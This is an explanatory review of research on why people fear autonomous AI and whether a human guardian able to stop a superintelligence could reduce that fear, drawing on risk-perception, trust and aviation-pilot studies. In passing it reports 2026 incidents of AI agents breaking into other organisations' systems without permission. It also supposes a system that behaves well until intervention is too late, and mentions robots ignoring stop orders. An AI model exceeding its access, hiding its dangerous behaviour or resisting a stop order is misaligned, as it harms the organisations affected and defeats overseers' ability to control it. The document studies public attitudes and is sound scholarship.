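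People can also fear a machine because it seems to lack part of a mind. Dong, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, surveyed 10,000 people about AI in six occupations, including judge, doctor and care worker. Participants rated how much each job called for eight traits, such as warmth, fairness and intelligence, how far AI could ever have those traits, and how much they feared AI in that job. They feared AI more in jobs that seemed to require traits they thought it could not have.

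These findings are also correlational, but they fit with the ones on agency. A very capable agent without warmth or fairness is more alarming than an incapable one without them, because it can do more damage. A human guardian might reassure people partly by supplying the missing traits. For example, a fair and compassionate person in charge of an AI judge could make up for some of the AI's coldness, if that person's character influenced the verdicts.

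### Dread and unfamiliarity

These psychological theories deal mainly with machines that resemble people. An older theory, the psychometric account of risk, explains why people fear some hazards more than others, whether or not the hazard has anything like a mind. Starting in the 1970s, the American psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, such as nuclear power, pesticides and bicycles, on many characteristics, then looked for patterns in the ratings.

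Most of the ratings fell along two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and involuntary. Unfamiliarity is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to show their effects. People tended to judge the hazards they dreaded most as the riskiest, and to most want governments to restrict them. Unfamiliarity was less closely related to perceived risk. Nuclear power scored high on both dimensions, and Dong and colleagues likewise attribute fear of it to the catastrophic results of failure or misuse.

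An autonomous superintelligence should score very high on dread because an accident could kill everyone, including people who never agreed to the risk, and might be impossible to stop. It should also score high on unfamiliarity because no such system exists, so there is no accident record. A dangerous system might also behave well until it was too late to intervene. But people who use chatbots every day may imagine superintelligence as a better chatbot, which would make it seem more familiar than it is.

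This placement is an inference from the theory, not a measurement. Research on public attitudes has concentrated on less capable AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, found artificial general intelligence almost absent from the empirical work. Researchers could test the placement directly by asking people to rate superintelligence on Slovic's scales alongside nuclear power, pandemics and present-day chatbots.

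According to the theory, a guardian who could stop the system should make it less dreadful, because lack of control is part of dread. But the worst possible outcome would be just as bad, and people outside the project would have no more choice about the risk. People who focus on how bad a disaster would be might therefore find little comfort in learning that it had become less likely.

### Films, human-like language and warnings

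A popular explanation is that people learned this fear from science fiction, which offers plenty of examples. Pauketat and colleagues note that the first recorded use of the word "robot" was in a play in which robots rebelled against humanity, and Gray and colleagues discuss *Terminator* and *Blade Runner* as more recent examples.

The existence of frightening films doesn't show that they caused the fear, though. Frightened people may be drawn to such films, and film-makers may choose subjects that already frighten audiences. The Minnesota truck driver who told AP about *Terminator* could have been using a familiar film to describe a worry from another source, such as the prospect of losing his job. To test whether the films cause fear, researchers would have to randomly assign people to watch either a film about rebellious machines or a comparable film without them, then measure their fear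 some weeks later.

Złotowski and colleagues showed that short videos can change what people say immediately after watching them, but their participants believed the robots in the videos were real. People might discount the same behaviour in a fictional robot such as the Terminator.

Critics of technology journalism similarly complain that writers encourage misplaced fears when they describe AI in human terms. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such language matters. They recruited Americans online between January and May 2026 and analysed the answers of 815 who passed a reading test. Most read seven or eight pages about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (which suggest things to buy or watch).

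For each technology, the researchers wrote one version with human-like language and one without. For example, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about the risk of losing control to AI, its effect on society, safety testing, replacement of human workers and responsibility for harm.

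The language made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. Across the two technologies combined, the data favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including loss of control, and were inconclusive on the other. But for language models alone, the result on loss of control was inconclusive. People read the text only once, so the experiment cannot rule out an effect from years of articles about machines that "think" and "want".

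A fifth group of 97 people read excerpts from three published articles about severe dangers from AI, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively, and the evidence for this change was extremely strong (a Bayes factor of about 147,000). They also became less confident that testing could make AI safe (a Bayes factor of about 37). The evidence was inconclusive on whether the warnings made people more afraid of AI escaping human control.

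The comparison was also weaker than the one for human-like language, because Hou and colleagues compared this group's answers before and after reading rather than with another group's answers. The questions about testing were different the second time, which could explain part of the change. The experiment also didn't vary who gave the warning, so it cannot show whether a warning from an expert frightens people more than the same words from a journalist. It does suggest that an article's content matters more than whether the writer uses human-like verbs.

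### Is the fear reasonable?

People may also have good reason to be afraid, though the explanations above could make the fear seem irrational. Dong and colleagues call some fears of AI legitimate and say that developers should address them, while attributing others to psychological barriers.

People can reasonably fear autonomous AI without believing that catastrophe is likely. Experts disagree about the danger, and someone who cannot judge between them may sensibly give weight to both sides. If one expert puts the chance of AI killing everyone at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%, a person who trusts them equally would estimate about 5%. Few people would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing, and refusing would be reasonable. The incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems without permission, add some direct evidence of danger.

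A psychological cause doesn't make a fear mistaken. People may have evolved to be afraid of large predators, but cougars are still dangerous. Likewise, it makes sense to dread a hazard that nobody can control more than one that somebody can, other things being equal. The reaction Złotowski and colleagues observed is also reasonable, because a robot that can ignore an order to stop is harder to keep safe.

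Some of the fear fits this view better than the rest. Dong and colleagues cite a survey in which 47% of North Americans were worried about harmful AI, compared with 25% in Southeast Asia and 11% in East Asia. AI systems and the governments that regulate them differ somewhat between regions, but probably not by enough to make the danger four times greater in North America than in East Asia. Culture, trust and familiarity probably account for some of the gap. Even if they do, we wouldn't know which region has the right level of fear, and East Asians could be worrying too little.

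Identity threat is harder to judge as reasonable or unreasonable. A person who feels diminished by a machine that writes better poetry may not be wrong about any fact, and evidence that the machine is safe would not address that feeling.

If the fear is largely reasonable, it ought to fall only when a guardian actually makes the system safer.

### What a guardian could change

A guardian is most likely to reduce the part of realistic threat that concerns safety, because someone able and willing to stop a system makes it less likely to hurt people. But realistic threat also includes threats to jobs and resources, which a guardian may have no power or reason to protect. An AI system that drives trucks perfectly under close supervision would still put the Minnesota driver out of work.

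The control would also belong to the guardian rather than the public. Participants in the virtual reality study reported how much control they themselves had, whereas most people would have no say over what a guardian did. They would have to rely on a stranger, as airline passengers rely on a pilot. Relying on a pilot comforts some nervous flyers and frightens others.

Some evidence suggests that a sense of control changes how people respond to threatening machines. PsyPost's *As robots threaten our jobs and identity people seek comfort*, a news report on a series of experiments, describes one in which a threat from robots made people more supportive of social hierarchy, but only if they had done a neutral writing task rather than one that boosted their sense of control. However, the outcome was support for hierarchy rather than fear, and boosting a person's own sense of control is very different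 from appointing a guardian.

Control may also matter less to people in some cultures. Dong and colleagues cite research in which Chinese participants considered it less important to control AI, and more important to connect with it, than European Americans did. A guardian whose main qualification is the power to shut the system down might therefore reassure Americans more than Chinese people.

Identity threat could remain even if the guardian's control were perfect. A superintelligence that obeys every order would still outperform the best humans at nearly everything, including the work people are proudest of. A guardian might help a little, because a human in charge would preserve some human dominance, and Stein and MacDorman count the loss of that dominance as part of this threat. But someone upset that machines can compose music or comfort the dying would still have the same reason to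 be upset.

People may adapt to this threat by changing their view of what makes them human. In *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, Xu, Li and colleagues ran three experiments with 920 participants and concluded that people who see more agency in robots come to regard agency as less important to being human. Someone who once thought that planning and deciding set humans apart might put more weight on love or humour instead. Identity threat could then fade as people got used to capable machines, whether or not each machine had a guardian.

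## How does trust in institutions affect fear of a technology?

People who trust the institutions in charge of a technology tend to see less risk in it. The correlation is modest on average, but it seems much stronger for technologies that people know little about. Researchers disagree about its cause. Trust may make people less worried, or people who already like a technology may find it easier to trust whoever manages it. A trusted overseer is much more likely to reduce fear if trust is at least partly the cause of the lower perceived risk.

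Most of this research measures perceived risk, acceptance or trust in the technology itself, so it is only indirect evidence about fear.

### Judging the people in charge

Hardly anyone can check whether a food additive, a phone mast or an AI system is safe, but people can form a view of whoever is responsible for it. In *Salient value similarity, social trust, and risk/benefit perception*, Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000) use the term "social trust" for trust in whoever is responsible for decisions about technology, the environment, medicine and other matters of public health and safety. It is close to institutional trust, but not identical to it.

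Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, tested whether people rely on social trust when they lack knowledge about a hazard. They asked 91 people to rate the risks and benefits of 25 hazardous technologies and activities, their own knowledge of each, and their trust in the authorities managing it. Trust in the authorities correlated strongly with perceived risk and benefit for hazards that people knew little about, but had no significant correlation with either for hazards they knew well.

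Trust also helped explain why people who think a technology is very useful often think it is safe, even though many useful things are not. The correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit shrank when Siegrist and Cvetkovich controlled for trust, so some people may infer both from their opinion of the authorities.

However, the sample had only 91 people. At that size, a correlation as high as 0.2 would usually not be statistically significant, so trust could still have had some connection with perceived risk for the familiar hazards. Familiar hazards may also differ in other ways: a cyclist's safety depends a great deal on the cyclist, so trust in the authorities might matter little there even to someone who knew nothing about bicycles.

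If trust does replace knowledge, a guardian should matter most to people who feel they know little about AI. The study relied on people's own ratings of their knowledge. Regular chatbot users may feel well informed and so rely less on their opinion of the guardian, even though nobody has experience of a superintelligence. People who say they know a great deal about AI also tend to be more concerned about it, so some of the most worried people might be the hardest to reassure by putting someone in charge.

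### Shared values and past performance

*Test of a Trust and Confidence Model in the Applied Context* (Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher, 2003), a study of electromagnetic fields, distinguishes trust, which comes from believing that someone shares your values, from confidence, which comes from past performance. A passenger may have great confidence in an airline whose planes never crash without knowing what its directors value. A voter may trust a new mayor who shares her values but has no experience of running anything.

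This resembles the distinction between moral trust and performance trust, but shared values are a stricter requirement than good intentions, because a guardian could want to do the right thing and still have values that half the public rejects.

The guardian of the first superintelligence would have no record of controlling one. People could look at how well the guardian had managed weaker systems, but someone who can control a trading program may be unable to control something much smarter than they are. Confidence would therefore be hard to earn at first, and reassurance would have to come mostly from shared values. People disagree about values, so it would be difficult to choose a guardian, and a retired general, for example, might reassure some people and alarm others.

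*Perception of risk* (Siegrist, Gutscher and Earle, 2005) also describes a general confidence, stronger in some people than in others, that everything is under control and uncertainty is low. People with a lot of this confidence might hardly need human oversight to feel reassured, while those with very little might find it unconvincing.

Researchers have found both strong and weak relations between trust and perceived risk. *Trust, Confidence and Cooperation model* cites a 2007 analysis by Earle, Siegrist and Gutscher in which the strength of the relation seemed to depend mainly on how morally important people considered the issue and how much they thought they knew about it. Superintelligence is unfamiliar and, to many people, morally very important, so results for a familiar or morally trivial hazard may be a poor guide to it.

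### Recreancy

The sociologist William Freudenburg thought research on perceived risk paid too much attention to the people who perceive risks and too little to the institutions that manage them. In *Risk and Recreancy* (1993), he used "recreancy" to mean institutions' failure to carry out their responsibilities vigorously enough to deserve the trust society places in them. Recreancy doesn't require bad intentions, and a safety inspector who signs the forms without visiting the site is recreant even if nothing goes wrong.

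The idea helps explain why people worry so much about technology even though the risk of death has fallen for more than a century. Freudenburg (2001), in *Risk, responsibility and recreancy*, suggests that specialisation may have caused both the worry and the fall in risk. For example, a family with its own well may have fallen ill more often than a modern household does, but it could inspect the well. The modern household depends on engineers, chemists and inspectors whom it will never meet, any of whom could neglect their work.

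In survey data on nuclear waste facilities, recreancy (the perceived failure of institutions to carry out their responsibilities) explained about three times as much of the variation in concern as sociodemographic and ideological variables combined. That ratio alone doesn't show that recreancy explains most of the variation, because if the other variables explained 5%, recreancy would explain only about 15%. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since someone already alarmed about nuclear waste might conclude that the people managing it must be failing.

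On this account, a guardian could have two opposite effects. People who think nobody is looking after the public's interests might be relieved to hear that someone now has a duty to do so. But the guardian would also be one more specialist they depend on and cannot check, and people who expect officials to neglect their duties would have little reason to expect better from a new one.

Harper and Weber (2023), in *Fiduciary Responsibility*, apply the idea to automated decisions. They use a later version, the "recreancy theorem", in which people judge institutions by their competence and integrity. On this view, people are more likely to accept a risky technology if it works, if it benefits the public, and if the institution using it acts with integrity. Harper and Weber argue that the Los Angeles police fell short on integrity in how they developed and used software to predict crime.

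The requirement of public benefit would limit what a guardian could achieve. Someone who sees no need for a superintelligence may not accept one just because an honest and competent person is in charge. Harper and Weber also cite a national survey on government surveillance of computer networks, in which people cared more about social justice than about their own interests. A guardian might therefore need to convince people that the system will harm neither them nor vulnerable groups. But the paper is a position statement with no new data, and it is about trust and support rather than fear.

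### Why trust falls faster than it rises

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle. His evidence came from research on nuclear energy, in which bad events affected people's reported trust much more than good events did. He did not think this asymmetry made the public ignorant or irrational. He saw conflict over risk as a side effect of participatory democracy, made worse by technological and social changes that destroy trust.

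A perfectly logical person could also lose trust faster than they gain it. Suppose you think a regulator is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that careful regulators have a serious lapse in 1% of years and careless ones in 20%. After a year without a lapse, the chance that the regulator is careful rises from 50% to only about 55%, because careless regulators usually have none either. After a year with a lapse, it falls to about 5%, and it would then take about 14 years without another lapse to get back to 50%.

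Later studies broadly support the principle. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and also found that negative events affected trust more than positive ones. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) describes two surveys, one about the nuclear power industry and one about the food supply. Both the type of news and people's initial trust made a difference, so existing trust may survive some bad news.

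This comparison is hard to make fairly because good and bad events are rarely the same size. A radiation leak is a much bigger event than a satisfactory inspection, so it would probably affect trust more even if people gave good and bad news equal weight. Questionnaire answers may also differ from how people's trust changes over months of real news.

A guardian's successes would be especially hard to notice, since most would be days when nothing happened, and one failure could undo the trust built over years. A guardian appointed now would also start after the incidents of summer 2026, which may already have damaged trust in the companies concerned. The polls that stayed flat after those incidents measured opinions about AI's effects and pace, so they could have missed a fall in trust in the people managing AI.

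### How much of perceived risk does trust explain?

Trust in institutions may not affect fear of a technology very much. Sjöberg (2001), in *Limits of Knowledge and the Limited Importance of Trust*, put the correlation between trust and perceived risk at only about 0.3 in strength, which means the two share about 9% of their variation. If you picked two people at random, the one with more trust would see less risk about 60% of the time.

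Sjöberg thinks trust matters so little because people believe there are limits to what experts know. In his studies, members of the public and politicians thought technology had many unknown effects, and the more strongly they believed this, the more risk they saw. This belief explained perceived risk better than trust did. Experts on nuclear waste seemed to think little in their own field was unknown.

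People can think that experts are honest and capable and still worry about a technology. You might trust your doctor completely and still refuse a drug that went on sale last week, because nobody knows its long-term effects. *The Effects of Epistemic Trust and Social Trust on Public Acceptance*, a study of GM food in China, uses "epistemic trust" to mean trust in the science behind a technology, as distinct from trust in the people managing it. It cites a study of a Swedish referendum on nuclear waste, which found that people might reject a proposed site even when they trusted the people responsible.

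An average correlation of 0.3 could hide large differences between hazards. If trust correlated with perceived risk at 0.6 for half of all hazards and not at all for the other half, the average would be 0.3. Siegrist and Cvetkovich found roughly this kind of split between unfamiliar and familiar hazards, so their results and Sjöberg's may be compatible. In a later review, *Trust and Risk Perception*, Siegrist (2021) argues that researchers should ask what form of trust people rely on in a given situation, as well as whether trust matters.

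Both accounts could be right about superintelligence. People know very little about it, so they may rely heavily on their opinion of the guardian. But they may also suspect that the guardian knows very little about it, and an honest guardian might have to admit this. A more trustworthy guardian would not help with this problem, but research showing how the system works might.

### Does trust cause people to see less risk?

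None of these correlations shows that trust reduces perceived risk. *Trust in risk regulation* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2005) used three sets of data on British attitudes to GM food to compare two explanations. In the "causal chain" account, trust in regulators affects how risky and beneficial the food seems, which affects whether people find it acceptable. In the "associationist" account, people have a general attitude to GM food, and their answers about risk, benefit and trust all express that attitude.

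The results favoured the associationist account. Trust in regulators looked more like a sign that people found GM food acceptable than a reason they did. Affect, a general good or bad feeling about something, accounted for much of what perceived risk, perceived benefit, trust and acceptability had in common.

Someone who thinks it is wrong to alter the genes of crops may distrust the food regulator because it approved GM crops. Appointing a more honest regulator would do little to change her mind, and she might come to distrust the new one too if it also approved them. Similarly, people who detest the idea of superintelligence might distrust any overseer who agreed to let one run.

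However, this evidence is also correlational, so it doesn't establish which account is right. Both could be partly true. Trust might reduce worry among people who have no firm view of a technology, and merely reflect the existing view of people who do.

*Trust, Risk, and Uncertainty Surrounding the Use of AI in Health Care*, a review of studies on public perception, also reports that perceived risk influences trust in AI, and that people who were very anxious about their health were less willing to accept a diagnosis from AI. These findings are about trust in the AI, but frightened people might just as easily become less willing to trust whoever oversees it.

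To separate cause from effect, researchers would have to change trust without changing anything else that affects fear. They could give everyone the same description of an AI system and its regulator, then tell a random half that the regulator is independent of the company and the other half that the company funds it. If the first group trusted the regulator more and feared the system less, greater trust would be a likely reason. A second experiment could give people good or bad news about the system and then measure their trust in the regulator. If only the second experiment had an effect, trust would seem to result from people's attitudes to the system.

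The wording would need care, because telling people that a regulator had shut down three dangerous AI systems might increase their trust in the regulator but would also tell them that dangerous AI systems exist. Learning this could offset or outweigh any reduction in fear from greater trust.

A cheaper method would be to interview the same people several times and see whether changes in trust come before changes in fear. This would give weaker evidence, because a news story could affect trust quickly and fear more slowly without the change in trust causing the change in fear.

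### AI as an institution

Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, apply ideas about institutional trust to AI. They point out that researchers studying trust in AI often imagine a user deciding whether to rely on a particular system. But AI affects most people through decisions about loans, jobs or policing, often without their knowledge, and they can neither assess each system nor avoid it.

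According to the paper, the public can only trust or distrust "AI-as-an-institution", meaning the whole arrangement of rules and enforcement around AI rather than the companies that build it. If people see companies release untrustworthy systems, they will conclude that this institution has failed.

Drawing on the British sociologist Anthony Giddens, Knowles and Richards say such an arrangement needs visible penalties for breaking its rules, because rules that people can break without punishment lose their legitimacy. It also needs officials with enough power to enforce the rules, and signs with an agreed meaning, such as the white coat that identifies a doctor in a hospital. For AI, Knowles and Richards propose standard documents about each system, which outside auditors could use to decide whether to allow it.

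The paper also argues that explaining to the public how an AI system works could reduce trust, by implying that people have to check the system themselves. People instead need to know that someone with the right skills has the resources to examine it and the authority to act on the result.

Knowles and Richards cite research suggesting that people trust a system more when it has checks on power than when it relies on the goodwill of powerful individuals. A guardian with sole authority over a superintelligence would be an extremely powerful individual, so people who believed the guardian could control the system might start to fear the guardian instead.

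A guardian might do more good as the visible representative of a larger system. Sociologists use the term "facework" for what representatives do to help people trust an institution they cannot observe directly. For example, a guardian could withdraw an AI system after a failed audit and publicly explain which rule the system broke and who checked it. People would then learn something about the rules and the auditors as well as the guardian.

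Harper and Weber want the public to see much more of how automated decisions are made. This only partly conflicts with Knowles and Richards's advice, since they object mainly to explanations of a system's inner workings. They agree that the public should be able to challenge AI systems and would like lawsuits to help set the standards. A guardian could follow both papers by publishing the reasons for approving a system without trying to teach everyone how it works.

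Visible penalties could also backfire. Knowles and Richards recommend announcing when regulators find and remove harmful AI, to show that the rules work. But each announcement is also bad news about AI, and under the asymmetry principle, bad news tends to have more effect than good. The public may think a regulator competent if it finds and stops a harmful system before anyone is hurt, but negligent if it acts only after a newspaper has reported the harm.

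Another of the paper's suggestions would not work for superintelligence. It advises representatives of AI to explain that a system's "intelligence" is limited to very specific tasks. This was reasonable advice for much of the AI of 2021, but the explanation would be false for a superintelligence by definition.

Knowles and Richards' argument is theoretical, and they did not test whether penalties or audits increase trust. They write about trust rather than fear, although they expect a sense of human control to help people "appropriately calibrate their fears".

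### Recent surveys on AI

Newer surveys link trust in institutions to attitudes towards AI, but the effect on fear remains uncertain. In *Beyond the machine*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026) analysed answers from 3,235 people in Japan and the United Kingdom, collected in November 2024. In both countries, people with more trust in the government, university scientists or other people in general also trusted AI more. This held after the researchers controlled for demographic differences and other attitudes.

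One explanation is that trust in institutions extends to the technologies they oversee. Another is that some people are more trusting in general. The result for trust in other people fits the second explanation quite well, because most other people have nothing to do with AI.

This study treats fear as a possible cause of lower trust in AI, with a stronger relation between the two in the United Kingdom than in Japan. It therefore doesn't estimate how much institutional trust reduces fear. If trust in government made people trust AI more by making them less afraid, controlling for fear would hide that part of the effect.

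People can worry about AI and still trust it. In Japan, people who believed that AI would replace their job trusted AI more, while in the United Kingdom this belief was unrelated to trust. Workers may expect to lose their jobs because they think AI will do the work well.

*From institutional trust to AI adoption* (Wang and Zhu, 2026) addresses the question more directly, because it relates trust in institutions to the perceived risk of AI in Chinese public services. In a pilot survey with 182 valid responses, people whose institutional trust was one standard deviation higher perceived 0.24 standard deviations less risk, which is similar to Sjöberg's figure from 25 years earlier.

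But the participants were graduate students of public administration, who may see government differently from most people. The risks were also those of ordinary services, such as privacy breaches and wrong decisions, rather than human extinction. The rest of the data were answers that a language model generated for simulated people. The simulation gave a similar result (0.27), but this adds little, because a model trained on text about trust and risk may just reproduce the pattern that researchers expect.

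Some researchers assume the direction of cause in their models. *Trust in artificial intelligence and AI-assisted social and civic decision-making*, a study of young people in Egypt, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, treats confidence in institutions and perceived risk as separate influences on trust in AI. This assumption is reasonable, but a model that starts from it cannot show whether confidence in institutions makes AI seem less risky.

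### How much could a guardian reduce fear?

This example uses invented numbers to show how the average effect of a guardian could depend on trust. Suppose researchers measure perceived control and fear on scales of 1 to 5. Learning about the guardian raises perceived control by 0.5 points among people who trust the institution that appointed the guardian, and by 0.1 points among those who do not. Each extra point of perceived control lowers fear by 0.4 points.

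Fear then falls by 0.20 points among those who trust the institution (0.5 × 0.4) and by 0.04 points among those who do not (0.1 × 0.4). If a quarter of people trust it, the average fall is 0.08 points (0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.04). That share is plausible, since Pickering and colleagues cite OECD data in which about a quarter of people in Japan and the United Kingdom reported high trust in their national government.

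An average fall of 0.08 points would be hard to detect. If fear had a standard deviation of one point, researchers would need about 4,900 people, half of whom had heard about the guardian, to have an 80% chance of finding it. The average would also hide differences in who was reassured. People who trust the institution probably see less risk to begin with, so the guardian would most reassure those who were least afraid.

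If half of the population trusted the institution instead of a quarter, the average fall in fear would be larger, at 0.12 points. But this assumes that people who came to trust it would react like those who already did. If trust mainly reflects a favourable attitude to AI, as Poortinga and Pidgeon found for GM food, then a campaign to improve the institution's reputation might hardly change their fear.

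Convincing people who distrust the institution that the control is real could help nearly as much. If the guardian raised their perceived control by 0.2 points instead of 0.1, the average fall would be 0.11 points, even if only a quarter of people trusted the institution. Outside audits and visible penalties might achieve this, because they give people who distrust the guardian some reason to believe in the control.

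## Did responsible humans reassure the public about earlier technologies?

Putting a person in charge has made people more willing to use some earlier technologies, especially when that person traveled with them. People are much more willing to fly with a pilot in the cockpit, but a pilot on the ground often makes them little or no more willing. A public body was responsible for nuclear waste from the start, but most people living near the proposed site still opposed it. Most of this research measures trust or willingness rather than fear.

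### Nuclear waste and the right to shut a plant down

In the late 1980s the US Department of Energy was planning to bury the country's most radioactive waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. *A structural model analysis of public opposition to a high-level radioactive waste* reports that most Nevada residents and almost all state officials opposed the plan. The public thought the risk was high, while nuclear experts thought it was very low.

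Slovic, Flynn and Layman (1991), in *Perceived risk, trust, and the politics of nuclear waste*, trace the opposition partly to images of dread that date from the discovery of radioactivity and that nuclear weapons later made real. They also blame the mishandling of waste at the country's military weapons facilities, which they say created a distrust that nobody could erase quickly. The federal government was therefore asking Nevadans to trust it to manage waste, which it had already done badly elsewhere.

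Policy analysts suggested that better management, more trust in the federal government or more economic benefits might reduce the perceived risk of a high-level nuclear waste repository. In *Trust as a determinant of opposition to a high-level radioactive waste repository*, Flynn, Slovic and colleagues (1992) used a 1989 survey of Nevada residents to model how perceived risk, trust in the managers and expected economic effects were related to opposition. As the title indicates, they considered trust one of the causes of opposition. *Public opposition to the siting of the high-level nuclear waste repository*, which used a separate 1988 survey, also found a strong relationship between political trust and perceived risk. Both analyses are correlational, so, as with GM food, some people may have distrusted the managers because they already opposed the project.

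In June 1989, Nevada's legislature made it unlawful for anyone, including a government body, to store high-level radioactive waste in the state, as Slovic and colleagues describe. The state wanted the power to stop the project rather than wait for a more trustworthy manager.

A survey about nuclear power suggests that giving overseers the authority to close a plant can increase public trust. Slovic asked people how much various hypothetical news items about a nuclear plant would affect their trust in its management. The only good news that had a substantial effect was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists would monitor the plant and could legally close it if they thought it unsafe. Kasperson cited this result two decades later in testimony to Congress, *Rebuilding Social Trust in the Management of Radioactive Waste* (2011).

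The board has both the power and the motive that a guardian would need. It can stop the plant, and its members have an obvious reason to put local people's safety first because they live nearby. A government inspector might have the same legal power but seem more concerned about electricity supplies or the department's reputation.

But the survey measured how people expected their trust to change, and a real board might disappoint them. Its members could quarrel, or keep the plant open when half the town wanted it closed. Tuler and Kasperson (2010) point out in *Social Distrust*, a report for a federal commission on nuclear policy, that experience with such arrangements is limited. To find out whether a board makes residents less afraid, researchers would need to survey towns with and without one, before and after its creation.

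### Pilots in the cockpit, on the ground or nowhere

Aircraft provide better evidence because researchers can vary where the pilot is and keep the rest of the description the same. Rice, Kraemer and colleagues (2014), in *Passengers from India and the United States Have Differential Opinions*, asked 104 Americans and 97 Indians to imagine a flight between two cities. The aircraft had a pilot in the cockpit, a pilot on the ground with a remote control, or an autopilot with no human involvement. The passenger was the participant, their child or a colleague.

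Each person rated all nine combinations for comfort, trust and willingness, on scales from −3 to +3. Rice and colleagues averaged the three ratings into a single score, so they didn't measure fear separately.

Americans and Indians both gave a high positive score to a pilot in the cockpit and negative scores to a pilot on the ground and to no pilot at all. The pilot on the ground scored no better than no pilot, even though that pilot would be flying the plane. Americans had stronger views than Indians in both directions.

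In *Indian and American Consumer Perceptions of Cockpit Configuration Policy*, Winter, Rice and colleagues (2015) found that people were strongly against having both pilots on the ground for a passenger flight, but most accepted it for cargo. A cargo plane can still crash into a town, so people seem to have been thinking mainly about those on board. The researchers also tested a compromise, with one pilot in the cockpit and another on the ground. In *Passenger Attitudes to Flying on a Single-Pilot Commercial Aircraft*, Stewart and Harris (2019) found that passengers preferred this compromise to a plane without a pilot, but liked it less than having two pilots in the cockpit.

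Fear seems to be part of the reason the arrangement of pilots affects people's willingness to fly. In *Which Passenger Emotions Mediate the Relationship Between Type of Pilot Configuration*, Rice and Winter (2015) found in two studies that fear, anger and happiness helped explain this effect. However, they varied only the pilots, not the emotions, so the link between emotions and willingness is a correlation.

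One possible reason people prefer a pilot on board is that the pilot would die in a crash too. *Remote pilots and 'shared fates'*, an article in the aviation magazine AEROSPACE, suggests that designers of ground stations should consider this "shared fate". A shared fate would be less reassuring in the guardian of a superintelligence, because even a reckless developer would share everyone's fate in a global catastrophe.

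Stewart and Harris held focus groups with 18 people in the United Kingdom about airliners with a single pilot. Some said they would feel better if someone on the ground could override the system. Others worried that the radio link would fail ("Wi-Fi fails all the time", one said) or be hacked.

The participants were also afraid of the pilot. Every group brought up the Germanwings crash of 2015, in which a pilot deliberately killed himself and everyone else on board. Some worried that a pilot might have a heart attack, or be tired or drunk. They saw a second pilot as a safeguard against the first. Giving a second person the power to overrule a guardian might likewise make people less afraid of the guardian.

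### Smaller effects in later experiments

Later research on air taxis (small aircraft for short trips) suggests that the effect of a pilot depends on how researchers ask about it. Kim and Zhang (2025), in *Willingness to use urban air mobility (UAM) as an airport shuttle*, surveyed 1,613 people in South Korea. About 58% were willing to use an air taxi with a pilot on board, compared with about 31% each for a remotely piloted one and a fully autonomous one.

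The air taxis also differed in speed and date of availability, so this result is weaker support for Rice and colleagues than it looks. The survey described the piloted one as available from 2025 at 150 km/h, and the autonomous one as available from 2035 at 300 km/h. Some people may have disliked the speed, or found it hard to say what they would do in ten years' time. Everyone also rated all three taxis, as in the experiment by Rice and colleagues, and doing so probably drew attention to the missing pilot.

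In a NASA experiment, Chancey and Politowicz (2020, *Public Trust and Acceptance for Concepts of Remotely Operated Urban Air Mobility*) avoided this comparison by randomly assigning each of 200 Americans to read about only one of five ways to run an air taxi. Participants then rated their intention to use it and its perceived risk on scales from 1 to 100.

| Who was in charge | Average intention to use | Average perceived risk |
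|---|---|---|
| Pilot on board | 56 | 45 |
| Pilot on the ground with full control | 47 | 53 |
| Pilot on the ground, with help from automation | 57 | 43 |
| Operator on the ground who watches many aircraft and can take over | 53 | 51 |
| Manager on the ground who watches many aircraft and sends them information | 49 | 54 |

Average responses in this experiment do not fall steadily as the pilot becomes more remote, although Kim and Zhang describe it as showing that trust did fall. People were about as willing to use an air taxi with a dedicated pilot on the ground and some automation as one with a pilot on board. The largest difference in willingness between having a pilot on board and any other arrangement was about nine points, with a standard error of about 7.6, so it could easily be due to chance. Chancey and Politowicz did find that people were less willing to use the aircraft with a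 fully remote pilot because they trusted the pilot less, but this result depends on a statistical model that links trust to willingness.

The operator who can take over is the most similar to a guardian, because both watch autonomous machines and step in during an emergency. This arrangement scored only slightly worse than having a pilot on board. But the experiment did not include an air taxi with no human involved, so it cannot show whether having an operator was better than having no one.

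In *Ready for take-off?*, Janotta and Hogreve (2024) gave 261 people in Germany a virtual reality flight in an air taxi. About half flew with a human pilot on board who supervised the flight, and the others flew in a fully autonomous aircraft. People who flew with a pilot trusted the air taxi more (standardised effect 0.20), and people with more trust felt less anxious (coefficient −0.625).

Multiplying the two gives −0.125, so according to this model, the pilot's presence increased trust, which reduced anxiety by a fairly small amount. But only the pilot's presence was randomly assigned, so the link between trust and anxiety is again a correlation. A direct comparison of anxiety in the two groups would be better evidence.

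Janotta and Hogreve also ran an online version with 341 people, who watched a video of the flight. They conclude that supervision matters most for trust among people who dislike risk. This is encouraging for the guardian proposal, since cautious people are probably among those who most need reassurance.

### How much the pilot does

Passengers may take comfort from a pilot partly because they overestimate how much the pilot flies by hand. Rice and Winter say in Undark's *As Aviation Becomes Automated, Passengers Still Want Human Pilots* (2019) that pilots of Boeing and Airbus airliners fly by hand for only three to six minutes of an average flight, mostly around take-off and landing. Survey participants tend to think pilots do much more manual flying.

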